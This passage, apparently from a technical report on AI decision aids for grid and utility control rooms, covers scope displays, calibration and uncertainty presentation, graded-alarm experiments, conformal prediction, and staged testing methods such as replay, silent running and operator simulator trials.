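The most direct way to distinguish a stopped system from a quiet one is to show operators whether the system is running and its data are fresh. For conventional systems, *Real-time Reliability Monitoring and Analysis Capabilities*, a standard in force in British Columbia since 2020, requires grid companies to notify operators when the alarm processor fails and to indicate the quality of real-time data.

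Such failures still happen. NERC's *State of Reliability* (2025) counts 42 significant failures of grid control systems in 2024, 27 of them a complete loss of monitoring or control. None of the 42 led to customers losing power. From 2020 to 2024, the average failure lasted 77 minutes, and the systems were available 99.992% of the time, or all but about 42 minutes a year per system.

A simple "running" light can be wrong, as FirstEnergy's diagnostic check was. PJM's *NERC Lessons Learned* (2025) describes a network fault that blocked data between two control centres although the secure connection between them was still active.

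Timestamps can mislead too. Dajewski (2025), in *NERC Lessons Learned*, describes a company that replaced a failed satellite clock with one that was 1,024 weeks behind, then lost monitoring and control when it made its servers follow the new clock. A common test of freshness subtracts a reading's timestamp from the current time and flags the reading if it is more than, say, 30 seconds old. If the computer's clock is almost 20 years behind, a correctly stamped reading has a negative age, so it passes the test even if it is an hour old. The test should also flag readings with timestamps later than the computer's time.

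Testing the whole chain is more reliable. Every ten minutes, a separate program could feed in an artificial reading that ought to trigger a warning, and check that the warning reaches a hidden part of the operator's screen. If it doesn't, the program interrupts the operator and pages the computer staff. The test must run on a separate computer, or one failure could stop both the decision aid and the test.

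An interruption is a better sign of system failure than a green light that goes out, because people stop looking at a light that is green 99.992% of the time. Notices that the whole system has failed would add little load, as they should be rare, but notices about individual readings could add a great deal. If 0.1% of 200,000 readings are late at any moment, the operator would have 200 flags to check. The system should mark late readings on the display and interrupt only when it can no longer assess something important without them.

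### Stating the scope

A system should also show which equipment and which problems it covers. The case for this comes mainly from incidents such as the one at MISO. If the tool there had shown that it didn't cover the area south of Star, operators would have known not to be reassured by its silence about that area.

A list in a manual is of little use to someone with 28 applications to keep track of. Shading the uncovered lines on the network diagram puts the information where the operator is already looking. For a leak detector, the map could shade districts with too few flow meters and show the smallest leak the system can find in each of the others.

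A tool's scope also depends on assumptions that can change within minutes. MISO's tool covered the second line that failed, but only on the assumption that the first was in service. So the display has to show the main assumptions and when someone last confirmed them.

Shading doesn't interrupt the operator, but it makes the diagram busier, and engineers have to update it whenever the network or the software changes. An outdated scope map is worse than none because it makes an unmonitored line appear safe.

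### Detecting unfamiliar conditions

No list of exclusions can cover situations that nobody foresaw. A model trained on past summers may estimate only a 1% probability of overload on the first hot day after a large power plant has closed, although its training data includes no such day. The software can check for such cases by measuring how far the current readings lie from the most similar ones in its training data. If the distance is too great, it reports that it can't judge the situation.

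An older form of silence in grid software occurs when the readings disagree so much with the network model that the state estimator can't find a solution. This happened at MISO in 2003 because the model didn't include the loss of a line in another utility's area. The failure was inconvenient, but it was less misleading than the results that the tool for watching groups of lines kept producing from an outdated model. Such mismatches are still a problem. NERC reports that failures of state estimation or contingency analysis rose from 6 in 2023 to 10 in 2024, mainly because of how companies modelled their neighbours' networks.

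Neither method finds every problem. A frozen sensor may show a familiar value, and an unusual day may be harmless. If a detector wrongly marks 1% of five-minute checks as unfamiliar, the operator gets nearly three messages a day, twice the attention budget in the French competition. During a six-hour storm, it might mark all 72 checks. One message when conditions become unfamiliar and another when they become familiar again would be enough.

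The message also has to tell the operator what to do, because "unfamiliar conditions" alone only adds worry. It could name the lines the aid can't assess and the display that shows their raw readings. The cockpit experiment suggests that this might help, since students shifted their attention to the gauges once they had learned that the alarm often missed faults. A message could prompt the same shift before the first miss. But the students had only three tasks, and an operator in a storm may be too busy to check the raw readings.

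### Information on request

When the system is silent, the operator still cannot tell whether the situation is normal or just below the warning threshold. A page the operator can open could show the most likely problem, its probability, the warning threshold and the time of the last check. An operator who gets a worrying phone call could then check whether the system's estimated chance of an overload is 0.01% or 2%.

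Such a page doesn't interrupt operators, but it helps only those who open it. In the spacecraft simulation, every reading was one click away, yet most of the students who had not experienced silent faults missed the first one. Students who had experienced them made about 19 requests for information a minute in quiet periods, compared with 14 in the other group. No operator could keep up either rate for a shift. The students who caught the first silent fault did not check measurably more than those who missed it, so opening a page more often may not be enough.

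Checking at set times is more realistic. A 30-second check every hour would take six minutes of a 12-hour shift, and operators could add one at each handover. They should also open the page whenever someone reports something that conflicts with a quiet screen. The page should first show when the system last finished assessing the equipment in question. When AEP first called at 14:32 on the day of the blackout, such a page would have shown FirstEnergy's operators that their alarm program had processed nothing for about 18 minutes.

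## How to show uncertainty

A page that shows a 2% chance of overload can reassure an operator after a worrying phone call only if overloads occur after about 2% of such estimates. The measurement, the cause or the remedy may also be uncertain, and the operator would check each differently.

### Four things to be unsure of

At 15:05 in the example of the overloaded line, the flow is 960 MVA and rising.

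| What is uncertain | The question for this line | How the operator can check |
|---|---|---|
| The measurement | Is the flow really 960 MVA? | Compare the meters at both ends |
| The problem | Will it pass 1,000 MVA in the next 30 minutes if nobody acts? | See whether the next readings follow the forecast |
| The cause | Is demand rising, or has a parallel line disconnected? | Look up the other line or phone its owner |
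| The remedy | Will changing the output of plants X and Y relieve the line? | Run a simulation and phone the plants |

Suppose the system assigns a 99% probability to the measurement being correct, 90% to an overload if the measurement is correct, 60% to its diagnosis of the cause, and 85% to its proposed remedy if everything before it holds. The probability that all four are right is 45%. An operator who sees "confidence: 45%" can't tell that the cause is the least certain part. The figure also understates the case for interrupting, which depends only on the 89% probability that the measurement is correct and there is an overload.

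A false reading carries through to the forecast, the diagnosis and the simulated remedy, so a display should show any doubt about a reading next to every conclusion that depends on it.

### Calibration

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match what happens. Engineers check it by grouping past forecasts with similar probabilities and counting how many came true. This invented record covers 550 overload forecasts.

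| Stated probability | Forecasts | Overloads expected | Overloads observed | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 400 | 20 | 22 | 5.5% |
| 20% | 100 | 20 | 19 | 19% |
| 50% | 40 | 20 | 13 | 32.5% |
| 80% | 10 | 8 | 4 | 40% |

The low probabilities are about right, but the high ones are much too high. Ten forecasts of 80% are enough to judge this, because if the true rate were 80%, the chance of four or fewer overloads in ten would be less than 1%.

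A common summary, the expected calibration error, averages the gaps between the stated and observed shares, weighted by the number of forecasts. Here it is only 2.5 percentage points because most of the forecasts are for quiet situations, even though the gap is 40 points in the forecasts an operator would take most seriously. A utility should ask its supplier for the whole table.

Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. Overloads followed 58 of the 550 forecasts, so a system that gave 10.5% every time would have been perfectly calibrated on this record but wouldn't have helped operators tell dangerous situations from safe ones. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for an overload and 0 for none. It improves when the probabilities are more accurate and when they separate the two kinds of situation more clearly.

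A calibration error matters more when it changes what the system should do. With the invented losses used for the decision rule, the system should recommend an action above about 19%, whether the true probability is 40% or 80%. Confusing 1% with 3% is worse because the warning threshold of 2.8% lies between them. This error is also very hard to detect. The chance of seeing two overloads after 100 forecasts of 1% is 18% if the true rate is 1% and 23% if it is 3%, so that result would barely help distinguish the two rates.

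When an operator heeds a warning and prevents the problem, the warning can look like a false alarm, which also distorts the count. Engineers have to replay such cases in a simulator without the operator's action.

Calibration can fail when conditions change, even if last year's table was perfect. Suppose a company reinforces its network and overloads fall from 1 in 100 checks to 1 in 1,000, while the readings that precede them look the same. By Bayes' rule, a forecast of 50% should fall to about 9%, but a model that nobody has updated will still give 50%. If overloads become more common instead, the model may stay silent when it should warn.

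### Warnings graded by probability

An operator in a hurry may not want a percentage. A likelihood alarm shows how probable a problem is by category, such as an amber light for a possible fault and a red one for a probable fault. The pre-alarms common in process plants instead show how close a measurement is to its limit or how much time is left. A problem's probability doesn't determine its severity, so a control room shouldn't use the same colours for both.

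*Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* (Wiczorek and Manzey, 2014) tested graded signals on 60 people in the simulated chemical plant from the cry-wolf experiments. Participants calculated chemical orders while a new container arrived every eight seconds. The system signalled 68 of every 100 containers, and about 29 of those 68 were faulty. Half the participants saw a red light for all 68. The others saw red for 16 containers, 14 of them faulty, and amber for the other 52, about 15 of them faulty.

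Among participants who couldn't check a signal, those with only red lights responded to about two thirds of them. Those with graded lights responded to 99% of the red lights and 31% of the amber ones, made fewer wrong decisions, and completed more orders.

The response rates suggest that graded lights reduced needless repairs but not missed faults, although Wiczorek and Manzey credit them with reducing both. If participants chose at random among lights of the same colour, both groups would have missed about 10 faulty containers, while the group with only red lights would have repaired about 26 good containers and the group with graded lights about 13. The graded group responded better to red lights, but it lost that advantage by ignoring most amber lights, which marked half of the faults the system detected.

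When participants could look at the container's data before deciding, the two groups were equally accurate. The group with graded lights still completed more orders, because it checked 92% of the amber lights but only 37% of the red ones. This advantage may not hold in a control room, where checking takes longer. *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information* (Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey) found no benefit from grading when the data was made harder to reach.

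### More grades, and a higher threshold

If two grades of warning help, three might help more. *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, by Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, tested one, two and three grades on 44 students in the same simulated plant. The students couldn't check the signals, but the researchers told them how often each grade was right.

| Signal | Share of signals that were right | Signals that students responded to |
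|---|---|---|
| One grade: red | 43% | 38 of 68 |
| Two grades: red | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| Two grades: yellow | 29% | 12 of 52 |
| Three grades: red | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| Three grades: amber | 50% | 12 of 18 |
| Three grades: yellow | 18% | 1 of 34 |

Students made fewer wrong decisions with each added grade, but only because they made fewer needless repairs. They missed as many faults as before. With three grades, they treated yellow almost exactly like silence, although about six of the 34 yellow lights marked a real fault.

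As in the cry-wolf experiments, the students had good reason to ignore such a weak signal, because a missed fault was no worse for them than a needless repair. The experiment therefore can't establish how many low-grade warnings operators would ignore, but it shows that people can easily come to ignore a third colour.

*The more the better?* (Balaud and Manzey, 2015) compared two, three and four grades of signal with 48 participants. Three and four grades led to more correct decisions than two, with no significant difference between them, so the results support using three. However, Wickens and Colcombe found no benefit from a second alert level in their flight experiment, though their levels showed how close the other aircraft was, not how likely a collision was.

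Raising the threshold for a signal worked better than adding grades. In *Do We Really Need More Stages?*, Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2020) gave one group of students an ungraded red light with a higher threshold than the ordinary one. It marked about half as many containers and, by its design values, left about 7 of 30 faulty ones unmarked. These students still missed fewer faults than those with any other system, because they followed the signals so consistently. Three grades came second, and two were not significantly better than the ordinary red light.

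This is the clearest evidence that a system that detects fewer faults can leave fewer unrepaired, at least when people can't check its signals. It doesn't mean that a utility should simply raise its thresholds. Faults made up 30% of the containers, far more than any utility would see, and the students might have responded to the weaker signals too if the penalty for misses had been heavier. Zirk and colleagues also doubt that designers would accept a system built to miss more faults, since they could be blamed for those it missed, and suggest three grades as a compromise.

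### Graded alarms in a simulated nuclear plant

In *Fault Diagnosis with Multi-State Alarms in a Nuclear Power Control Simulator* (Ragsdale, Lew and colleagues, 2012), sixty students did a task closer to an operator's, using valves and heaters to keep water level, flow and temperature steady. On a second screen, turned away at an angle, they received messages about two possible faults, a steam line break and a ruptured steam generator tube. If they acknowledged a message, they saw the indicators and had to decide whether the fault was real. When both faults occurred together, the steam line break made the indicators for the ruptured tube misleading.

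In the ungraded version, the word "Alarm" was right half the time. In the graded version, "Alarm" was right 90% of the time and "Warning" was right 10% of the time. The researchers scored how well students separated real faults from false signals, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for no mistakes.

| Task | Ungraded | Graded |
|---|---|---|
| Responding to steam line messages | 0.47 | 0.92 |
| Diagnosing the steam line break | 0.92 | 0.97 |
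| Diagnosing the ruptured tube | 0.66 | 0.76 |

The large gain in the first row comes mostly from the information in the signal. An alarm that is right half the time provides no useful information, while signals that are right 90% and 10% of the time almost reveal the answer. Few real detectors separate faults this well. The gains in diagnosis are smaller but more convincing, because the students also had the indicators for that task. *A study on trust in alarms in a nuclear power plant microworld* (2015) reports the same pattern in nearly the same words, so it may describe the same experiment.

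The grading also had a drawback. Students tended not to respond to "Warning", so they opened the indicators less often. When only the steam line messages were graded, students often didn't confirm whether the steam line had broken, which made the messages about the tube harder to interpret. In a control room, a weak warning about one fault may explain a strong warning about another. If operators are likely to ignore the lowest grade of warning, the system should show those warnings on a page next to related ones instead of interrupting operators with them.

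### Numbers, ranges and words

Words such as "possible" and "likely" are quick to read, but "likely" may mean 55% to one operator and 90% to another. The students in the graded-alarm experiments had practised on 60 or 100 containers, and in two of the studies the researchers also told them how often each grade was right. A new operator who sees only the word has had neither the practice nor this information. A display can show the word for speed and the number beside it, as in "likely (about 90%)".

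Forecasts are usually shown as a line with a shaded range around it. *Decisions in the Balance* provides the best evidence on this format because it includes professional grid operators. Participants used uncertain wind forecasts to decide whether to shut off a circuit to prevent a wildfire. The first of four experiments compared 15 kinds of chart and five kinds of text. Charts of the same forecasts led to very different decisions, depending mainly on how wide the shaded area looked and whether any part of it crossed the danger limit. Letting people choose or combine charts didn't remove the effect. Operators with experience of real shutoffs were more cautious overall, but the same visual cues influenced them.

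A designer therefore affects the decision by choosing the width of the range. The upper edge of a range covering the middle 50% of outcomes crosses the limit when the chance of exceeding it reaches 25%, compared with 2.5% for a 95% range. If people act when the shading touches the limit, the designer should choose a range that touches it at the probability that justifies acting. A 95% range roughly matches a warning threshold of 2.8%, while a 50% range would suit a disruptive step such as cutting off customers. Nobody has tested this rule with operators, but it follows from how they read the charts.

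*Mixed Uncertainty in One View* (Fygenson, Padilla and Matzen, 2026) used the same shutoff task to test a label for doubts that the range can't express, such as a factor the model leaves out. More than 900 members of the public took part in three experiments. They saw a 50% range, and most also saw whether the forecaster's confidence was low, medium or high. Participants earned 5 cents for a right decision, paid 2 cents for each shutoff and lost 10 cents if they left the circuit on and the wind passed 50 miles an hour. These payments made shutting off the better choice when the chance of the wind passing that speed was above 35%.

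In the first experiment, a "low confidence" label made people more likely to shut off the circuit when the chance shown on the chart was 25%, and less likely when it was 50% or 75%. Outcomes were set to match the chart regardless of the label, so both shifts moved people away from the choice that paid more. A "high confidence" label changed little. Participants evidently took low confidence as a reason to doubt whichever action the chart suggested, though in real operation it may be a good reason for caution. A more useful label would state the source of the doubt and the likely direction of the error, for example "forecast omits gusts, so peaks may be higher".

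The second experiment added blurred, transparent or coloured symbols to the text label, and the third applied similar effects to the range itself. Several of these designs worked about as well as the text label alone, and the symbols brought no overall improvement. Participants rated text as a more intuitive sign of uncertainty than blurred or transparent symbols. They strongly associated the red, yellow and green symbols with danger, so an operator could misread a red mark meant to show low confidence as a sign of high risk.

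### Scenarios and ranked causes

A range doesn't show the different ways events might unfold. If four forecasts put tomorrow's overload on different lines, averaging them could show a mild overload on all of those lines and hide the need for different plans. TenneT's day-ahead design, still untested, avoids this by keeping the forecasts separate. Fygenson and colleagues cite earlier research in which people trusted a summary chart more than a chart of several forecasts, but that doesn't show that the summary chart led to better decisions.

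A ranked list of possible causes suits a fault that has already happened. NASA's Vista used such lists, but the only reported result is that users liked the software. A ranking is most useful when it includes the one reading that would distinguish between the top two causes, such as the volume of missing oil at Marshall.

Goodwin and colleagues at Monash University, who filmed operators' eye movements in Australia, included uncertainty in their 25 guidelines for control room displays. They advise showing confidence levels or prediction ranges instead of a single answer, with a summary first and details on request. They drew this advice from published research and didn't test it on operators. They also found that the operators' screens already used at least 15 contrasting colours to highlight data and five background colours, so operators would have to distinguish any colour added for uncertainty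 from all of these. About 8% of Australian men have difficulty distinguishing some colours, most often red and green, so traffic-light grades also need to differ in shape or position.

### Ranges and lists with a chosen success rate

A range's reliability depends on the method that sets its width. Conformal prediction turns any model's output into a range or a list that contains the right answer at a chosen rate, called the coverage. It does this by measuring the model's errors on past cases that engineers kept out of its training.

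For the overloaded line, engineers could record how far the forecast was from the actual flow on each of 99 past afternoons, then sort these errors from smallest to largest. For 90% coverage, they would use the 90th error, since (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. If that error is 70 MVA, a forecast of 1,060 MVA for 15:30 becomes a range from 990 to 1,130 MVA.

This works because, if today resembles the past afternoons, today's error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in a ranking with the 99 earlier errors. It therefore has a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest of those 99. This holds even if the model is poor or its own probabilities are miscalibrated, although a poor model produces a wide range.

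The same method can produce a list of causes. Suppose that in 90 of 99 past faults, the diagnostic model gave the true cause a probability of at least 15%. For a new fault, the system lists every cause that gets at least 15%. If the model gives 50% to a rupture, 35% to column separation, 10% to a faulty meter and 5% to everything else, the operator sees the first two. A longer list means the model is less able to tell the causes apart.

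The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that the new case and the old ones were equally likely to come in any order. Control room data often violate this assumption because readings five minutes apart resemble each other more than readings from different months, and a new power plant makes old errors a poor guide to future ones. Engineers can keep replacing old errors with recent ones, which helps with gradual change but not on the first unusual day.

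Coverage is also an average. If one afternoon in ten is stormy, a system could reach 90% overall while covering 94% of ordinary afternoons and only 54% of stormy ones. Engineers can calculate a separate range for storms if they have data from enough past storms. Promising 90% takes at least 9 past cases, and promising 99% takes at least 99. A pipeline company with only eight confirmed ruptures in its records can't promise that its lists will include 90% of ruptures unless every list includes a rupture. Always listing a rupture might be sensible for some alarms, given what happened at Marshall.

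### Language models' stated confidence

A language model can add "90% confident" to a diagnosis, but it produces that number the same way it produces the rest of its text. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2024) found that several models were generally overconfident when asked to state their confidence in their answers, with most figures between 80% and 100%. An operator can't use such figures to tell good answers from bad ones, because nearly all the answers look good.

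A model's internal probabilities can be more reliable than the ones it writes. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that the model's internal probabilities for multiple-choice answers were well calibrated after its initial training, but less so after the later training that made it a helpful assistant. Many suppliers don't give customers access to the internal probabilities.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025), in *What large language models know and what people think they know*, found that users who read a model's usual explanations overestimated how often it was right. Longer explanations raised users' confidence even when the answers were no more accurate. Rewording the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence narrowed the gap between perceived and actual accuracy. A control room tool could apply these findings by writing "possible" when the measured success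 rate is low and by keeping its explanations short.

Models have improved a great deal since these tests, and newer ones may state their confidence more accurately. But none of the tests covered alarms or switching, so a utility can't assume that good results on other topics apply to its own questions. It can check by building a calibration table from a few hundred past incidents with known answers. Until the table shows that the model's stated confidence matches how often it is right, the tool should take its percentages from a forecasting program or a detector with a measured record, and use the language model only to phrase them.

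Asking a model the same question ten times and counting the matching answers gives another estimate of confidence. This can expose answers that are close to guesses, but not errors in the data, because a false meter reading may lead to the same wrong answer all ten times.

### One warning, written badly and well

At 15:05, a poorly designed system might send this message about the overloaded line:

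> AI ALERT: Potential critical overload detected on line 14 due to high demand. Confidence 87%. Please take appropriate action.

The 87% could refer to the overload, the demand or the whole message. "Potential" and "critical" give conflicting impressions of the risk, and the message omits both the limit and the time. The cause appears as a fact, and the request for action doesn't specify what to do.

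A better warning uses the same data:

> **Line 14 is likely (about 90%) to exceed its normal rating of 1,000 MVA at about 15:15 if nobody acts.** The flow is now 960 MVA, and the meters at both ends agree. At 15:30 it is expected to be between 990 and 1,130 MVA. The cause is unclear, but it could be rising demand or the loss of the neighbouring company's parallel line. There has been no status from that line since 14:50. There is no tested remedy yet.

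An operator who is on the phone can read the first line and stop there. One with more time can see that the 15:30 range stays below the emergency rating of 1,150, so there is probably still time for a remedy that keeps customers connected. The message also shows that the first check worth making is a call to the neighbouring company. The record behind the 90% can stay one click away. It might show, for instance, that 44 of 50 such forecasts came true when engineers replayed them without the operator's actions.

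## How to test the system before operators depend on it

A replay in which 44 of 50 forecasts came true is good evidence that the forecasts are accurate, but it doesn't show how many warnings the control room would get on a stormy night or whether an operator would notice the wrong ones. A utility can find this out in stages, starting with cheap tests that put nobody at risk. It replays past events, simulates rare ones, runs the system on live data with the output hidden, and tries it with working operators in a simulator. Operators start using it on the job only after these tests, in a limited way that the utility can reverse.

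### What to count

Testing a system that chooses between silence, a warning and a recommendation takes more than a single accuracy figure. The six measures below cover the system's choice and how operators respond to it.

| Measure | How to calculate it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| False warnings per shift | Warnings with no problem behind them, divided by the number of shifts | The average hides the worst nights |
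| Share of problems signalled in time | Problems signalled while a remedy could still work, divided by all problems | An ordinary tally also counts warnings that came too late |
| Share of recommendations correct | Recommendations that would solve the problem without causing another, divided by all recommendations | Easy cases raise it |
| Wrong advice accepted | Wrong recommendations that operators followed, divided by all the wrong ones they saw | Real errors may be too rare to count |
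| Right advice rejected | Right recommendations that operators turned down, divided by all the right ones they saw | The operator may have had a better remedy |
| Problems found during silence | Problems that an alarm, a field crew or a customer revealed while the system was silent | It leaves out problems nobody found |

The testers have to define "in time" and "correct" before they see any results. For the overloaded line, a warning would have to arrive by 15:05 and a recommendation by 15:11.

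A trial should report both how often operators follow right recommendations and how often they follow wrong ones. Suppose operators see 32 right recommendations and 8 wrong ones. They follow 28 of the right ones and 3 of the wrong ones, so they decide correctly in 33 of 40 cases. A crew that followed every recommendation without checking it would decide correctly in 32. The overall scores are almost equal, but the second crew accepted all eight wrong recommendations, while the first accepted three.

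The company also needs to limit all six together, because a system can improve one by worsening another. For example, a system that always stays silent gives no false warnings, but it also fails to warn operators of real problems.

### Replaying past events

In a replay, engineers feed recorded readings, alarms and forecasts to the system in the order they reached the control room. They then measure false warnings, timely signals and calibration. On a grid, they can also test each recommendation in the network model.

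The replay has to use the data as they stood at the time of each event. Archives often contain readings that somebody corrected later, and a system tested on the corrected values will perform better than it would have during the event. The test events also have to come from a period that the developers didn't use for training. Choosing test cases at random from the whole archive isn't enough, because two readings taken five minutes apart are nearly the same case.

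Testing against even an accurate archive gives misleading results, because operators changed the outcomes. Suppose that on 50 afternoons a line would have overloaded if nobody had acted. Operators prevented 40 of these overloads, so the archive shows only 10. Suppose also that the system would have warned on 45 of the 50 afternoons, including 9 of those 10, and at no other time. All 45 warnings would have been correct, but 36 would look like false alarms in the archive, and the system's positive predictive value (PPV) would appear to be 20% instead of 100%.

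A model trained on the same archive would learn to classify the situations operators handle best as safe, so it would stay silent in them. Operators who came to rely on that silence might then stop handling those situations.

For a grid, engineers can correct the record by simulating each afternoon without the operator's action. To do this, they need to know what the operator did and when, but instructions given by telephone may not be in the log. If the network model isn't good enough for this simulation, experienced staff may have to judge what would have happened.

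A replay also can't show how an operator would have responded to new advice, or what would have happened if they had followed it. If the system recommends switching a line that the operator left alone, the later readings only show what happened without the switch.

The archive's other weakness is that it contains few disasters. These few are usually well known within the company, so developers may have designed the system around them.

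### Simulating rare events

When the available data lacks disasters, engineers can create artificial ones for testing. They can run the whole event in a simulator or add it to real data, for example by changing one night's flow and pressure readings to show the effects of a burst main. They vary the event's size, location and time of day, and combine it with a frozen meter or a lost data link.

A computer can work through hundreds of such cases overnight. The results show which kinds of problem the system detects, how small a leak it can find, how early it signals and whether its remedies work. They can't show the PPV or the number of false warnings per shift, because the engineers decided how often problems occur in the tests.

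The simulated events may also be easier to detect than real ones. If developers trained the model with the same simulator, it may rely on features of simulated bursts that real bursts lack. Testing with a second simulator reduces this risk. A water company can also open a hydrant at night and check whether the system detects the flow.

The 2021 grid competition went no further than this stage.

### Silent running

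Silent running means running the system on live data without showing operators its output. The system logs each warning and recommendation, with the time and the probabilities behind it. Silent running is the best way to measure how many false warnings operators would get per shift, because the data arrive with their usual delays and gaps, and problems occur at their natural rate.

Running the system silently also gives engineers time to tune it. In Cincinnati, operators had to investigate alerts while engineers were still improving the sensors and settings. A silent run would have spared them some of that work.

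An experienced operator should judge which of the hidden warnings were justified, seeing only the information available at the time. Knowing the system's output and what happened next makes it hard to judge fairly. The moments of warning should be mixed with quiet ones so that the operator can't tell which are which. Random quiet moments will contain hardly any missed problems, so the sample should favour those in which the probability was just below the warning threshold. Reviewers should also examine every problem that an alarm, a crew or a customer revealed.

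Suppose the log records 90 false warnings in 60 shifts, or 1.5 per shift. If the warnings were independent, the true rate would probably lie between 1.2 and 1.8. Warnings tend to come in clusters, so the real uncertainty is larger. A trial from May to July gives no information about false warnings during frost, however many shifts it covers.

The company needs a rule for when the hidden system correctly detects a problem that the operators have missed. If it gives a 95% probability of a burst main at two in the morning, withholding the warning to protect the experiment could let a street flood. An engineer on call could receive the most serious warnings, phone the control room, and mark those cases in the log. This will make the measurements for serious problems less clean, but that is a small drawback compared with missing a real emergency.

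Silent running can't show how the system will change operators' behavior. In the simulated cockpit, students with better alarms appeared to catch fewer of the faults their alarm missed. Operators who can't see the system's output have no reason to watch less closely, so during silent running they may catch problems that they would miss once the output is visible.

### Trials in a simulator with working operators

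Operators first use the system in a simulator, with their usual screens and telephone calls. They handle some scenarios with it and comparable ones without it. The testers measure whether the grid or plant ends up in a better state with the system, how long that takes, and how operators respond to right and wrong advice.

The trial must include planted mistakes, because an aid that is right 95% of the time has a 36% chance of making no errors in 20 recommendations. If the spacecraft experiment had stopped after the aid's 18 correct diagnoses, the aid would have passed, even though it misled nearly half the students on the next fault.

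The trial needs to include both wrong advice and events for which the system gives no recommendation or warning, because people who have learned to catch one kind of error may still miss another.

Another scenario should have the system fail without any obvious sign. The testers could freeze its forecast while the "running" light stays green, then measure how long the crew takes to notice and how well the crew works without the system. In 2003, FirstEnergy's operators took 88 minutes to report such a failure.

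Planted errors should resemble mistakes the system made in replays and silent running. If the errors are absurd, operators will catch them easily and the result will look too good. If there are too many, operators will start to distrust everything. One wrong recommendation after 15 or 20 right ones is closer to real use. Testers should ask operators what they saw immediately afterwards, because a log of opened screens can't show that.

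People also pay more attention when they know someone is watching. A trial of a day or two can't show whether an operator will still check the two-thousandth recommendation.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose a system detects all the simulated bursts in a test. If its true miss rate is p, the probability of no misses in n independent trials is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

After 60 clean trials, the company can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 5%, because a system with a 5% miss rate would have only a 4.6% chance (0.95⁶⁰) of getting through them without a miss. It can't say that the rate is below 1%, because a system that misses 1 burst in 50 would pass the same test 30% of the time. Showing that takes about 300 clean trials. At 95% confidence, the upper limit on the miss rate is about 3 divided by the number of clean trials.

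Each miss makes the test longer.

| Misses in the test | Trials needed to show a miss rate below 5% | Trials needed to show a miss rate below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |

The company has to choose the number of trials and how many misses to allow before testing starts. If it keeps adding trials until the result is good enough, the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

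Running 60 trials is easier than making them independent. If the trials are copies of one burst in the same pipe, each starting at a different hour, the system may pass or fail all of them for the same reason. Six crews with ten scenarios each also provide fewer than 60 independent trials, because a crew that misunderstands an amber warning may do so every time. The result also applies only to the mix of events in the test, since a system that finds every large burst may miss most of the small ones.

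A company can easily run three hundred trials on software, but not on its operators. With eight operators, it would have to show each of them 37 or 38 wrong recommendations, and they would expect the next one long before the end. If each operator sees only one wrong recommendation and nobody follows it, the true rate at which operators follow wrong recommendations could still be as high as 31%. Similarly, if a pipeline company's system detects all eight ruptures in its archive, the true rate at which it misses ruptures could still be as high as 31%.

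A small trial can expose a weakness serious enough to reject a design, but it can't show that errors will be rare. If 40% of operators would follow a certain kind of wrong advice, the chance that at least one of eight does so is 98%. The company has to limit the harm from remaining errors in other ways, such as checking each action in a network model or withholding recommendations that operators couldn't reverse.

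### PNNL's contingency recommender

The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has tested a recommender called ACAT, a neural network that proposes ways to remove the violations that contingency analysis predicts. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022) describes the evaluation method and a pilot with one participant. He worked in a replica control room on a standard test grid with 118 nodes. Over three part-days, he trained with the software, then tackled seven scenarios, both with ACAT and with written procedures alone.

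A chest harness recorded the participant's heartbeat, because the intervals between beats vary less when mental workload rises. After each trial he filled in questionnaires on workload and trust, and the researchers interviewed him. The software calculated two penalties, one for the changes he made to the grid and one for the limits still violated afterwards.

In five of the seven scenarios, he trusted ACAT less than the written procedures on every aspect of trust, with average ratings of 1.7 to 2.3 out of 5 for ACAT and 3.0 to 3.3 for the procedures. His heartbeat data suggested a higher workload with ACAT in several scenarios, although his own workload ratings hardly differed. He was usually slower with ACAT, but the difference could be due to chance.

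The interviews with the test participant produced the most useful findings. ACAT recommended disconnecting customers too often, and the participant managed every scenario without doing so. ACAT also identified places by node number, whereas operators know substations by name, so they had to translate each recommendation. One person was enough to find these faults, and the developers could fix them before taking up a whole crew's time.

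The performance scores are weaker evidence because he saw each scenario at least twice. In one scenario, the penalty for his changes fell from 369 without ACAT to 182 with it, and Wenskovitch and colleagues conclude that the tool helped. But he had already solved that scenario, and repeating it without ACAT also reduced the penalty, to 285.

Testers should score the final state of the grid, because a test that scores only the operator's plan can record a success when violations remain. In one scenario, an operator with the ACAT decision aid available found a plan on the study screen that removed every violation. On the live console, he left out one step because he was confident it was unnecessary. The remaining violations scored 79, compared with 46 when he had worked without ACAT.

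In the hardest scenario, the contingency analysis program couldn't find a solution, leaving the operator with the procedures and, in one trial, ACAT. This tested the failure of another tool, but the researchers never made ACAT itself fail or give wrong advice.

*Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance* (Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) describes its participant as a research engineer with a doctorate who had worked for several utilities and had experience of real-time operation. He wasn't a working operator, because pandemic restrictions had made operators hard to recruit.

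Later experiments used operations engineering staff. *Human-Centric Contingency Analysis Metrics for Evaluating Operator Performance and Trust* (Anderson, Jefferson and colleagues, 2023) scored adjustments such as changes in generation, with lower scores meaning less intervention. People with a recommender scored the same as or lower than people without one in 57% of scenarios, and lower than the recommender alone in 83%. Adding a person to the software therefore lowered the score more often than adding the software to a person did, even though the 57% includes ties.

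The laboratory has also studied whether people can learn where a model fails. In Fallon, Yin and Anderson's *Method for Generating Expert Derived Confidence Scores* (2022), one expert studied some decisions made by a program that classifies grid events, then rated his confidence in its handling of similar events. PNNL (2023) reports that a few hours of this work produced confidence scores much better than the program's own, and in some analyses twice as accurate. The logs from silent running would suit this exercise because they contain the system's real mistakes on the operators' own network.

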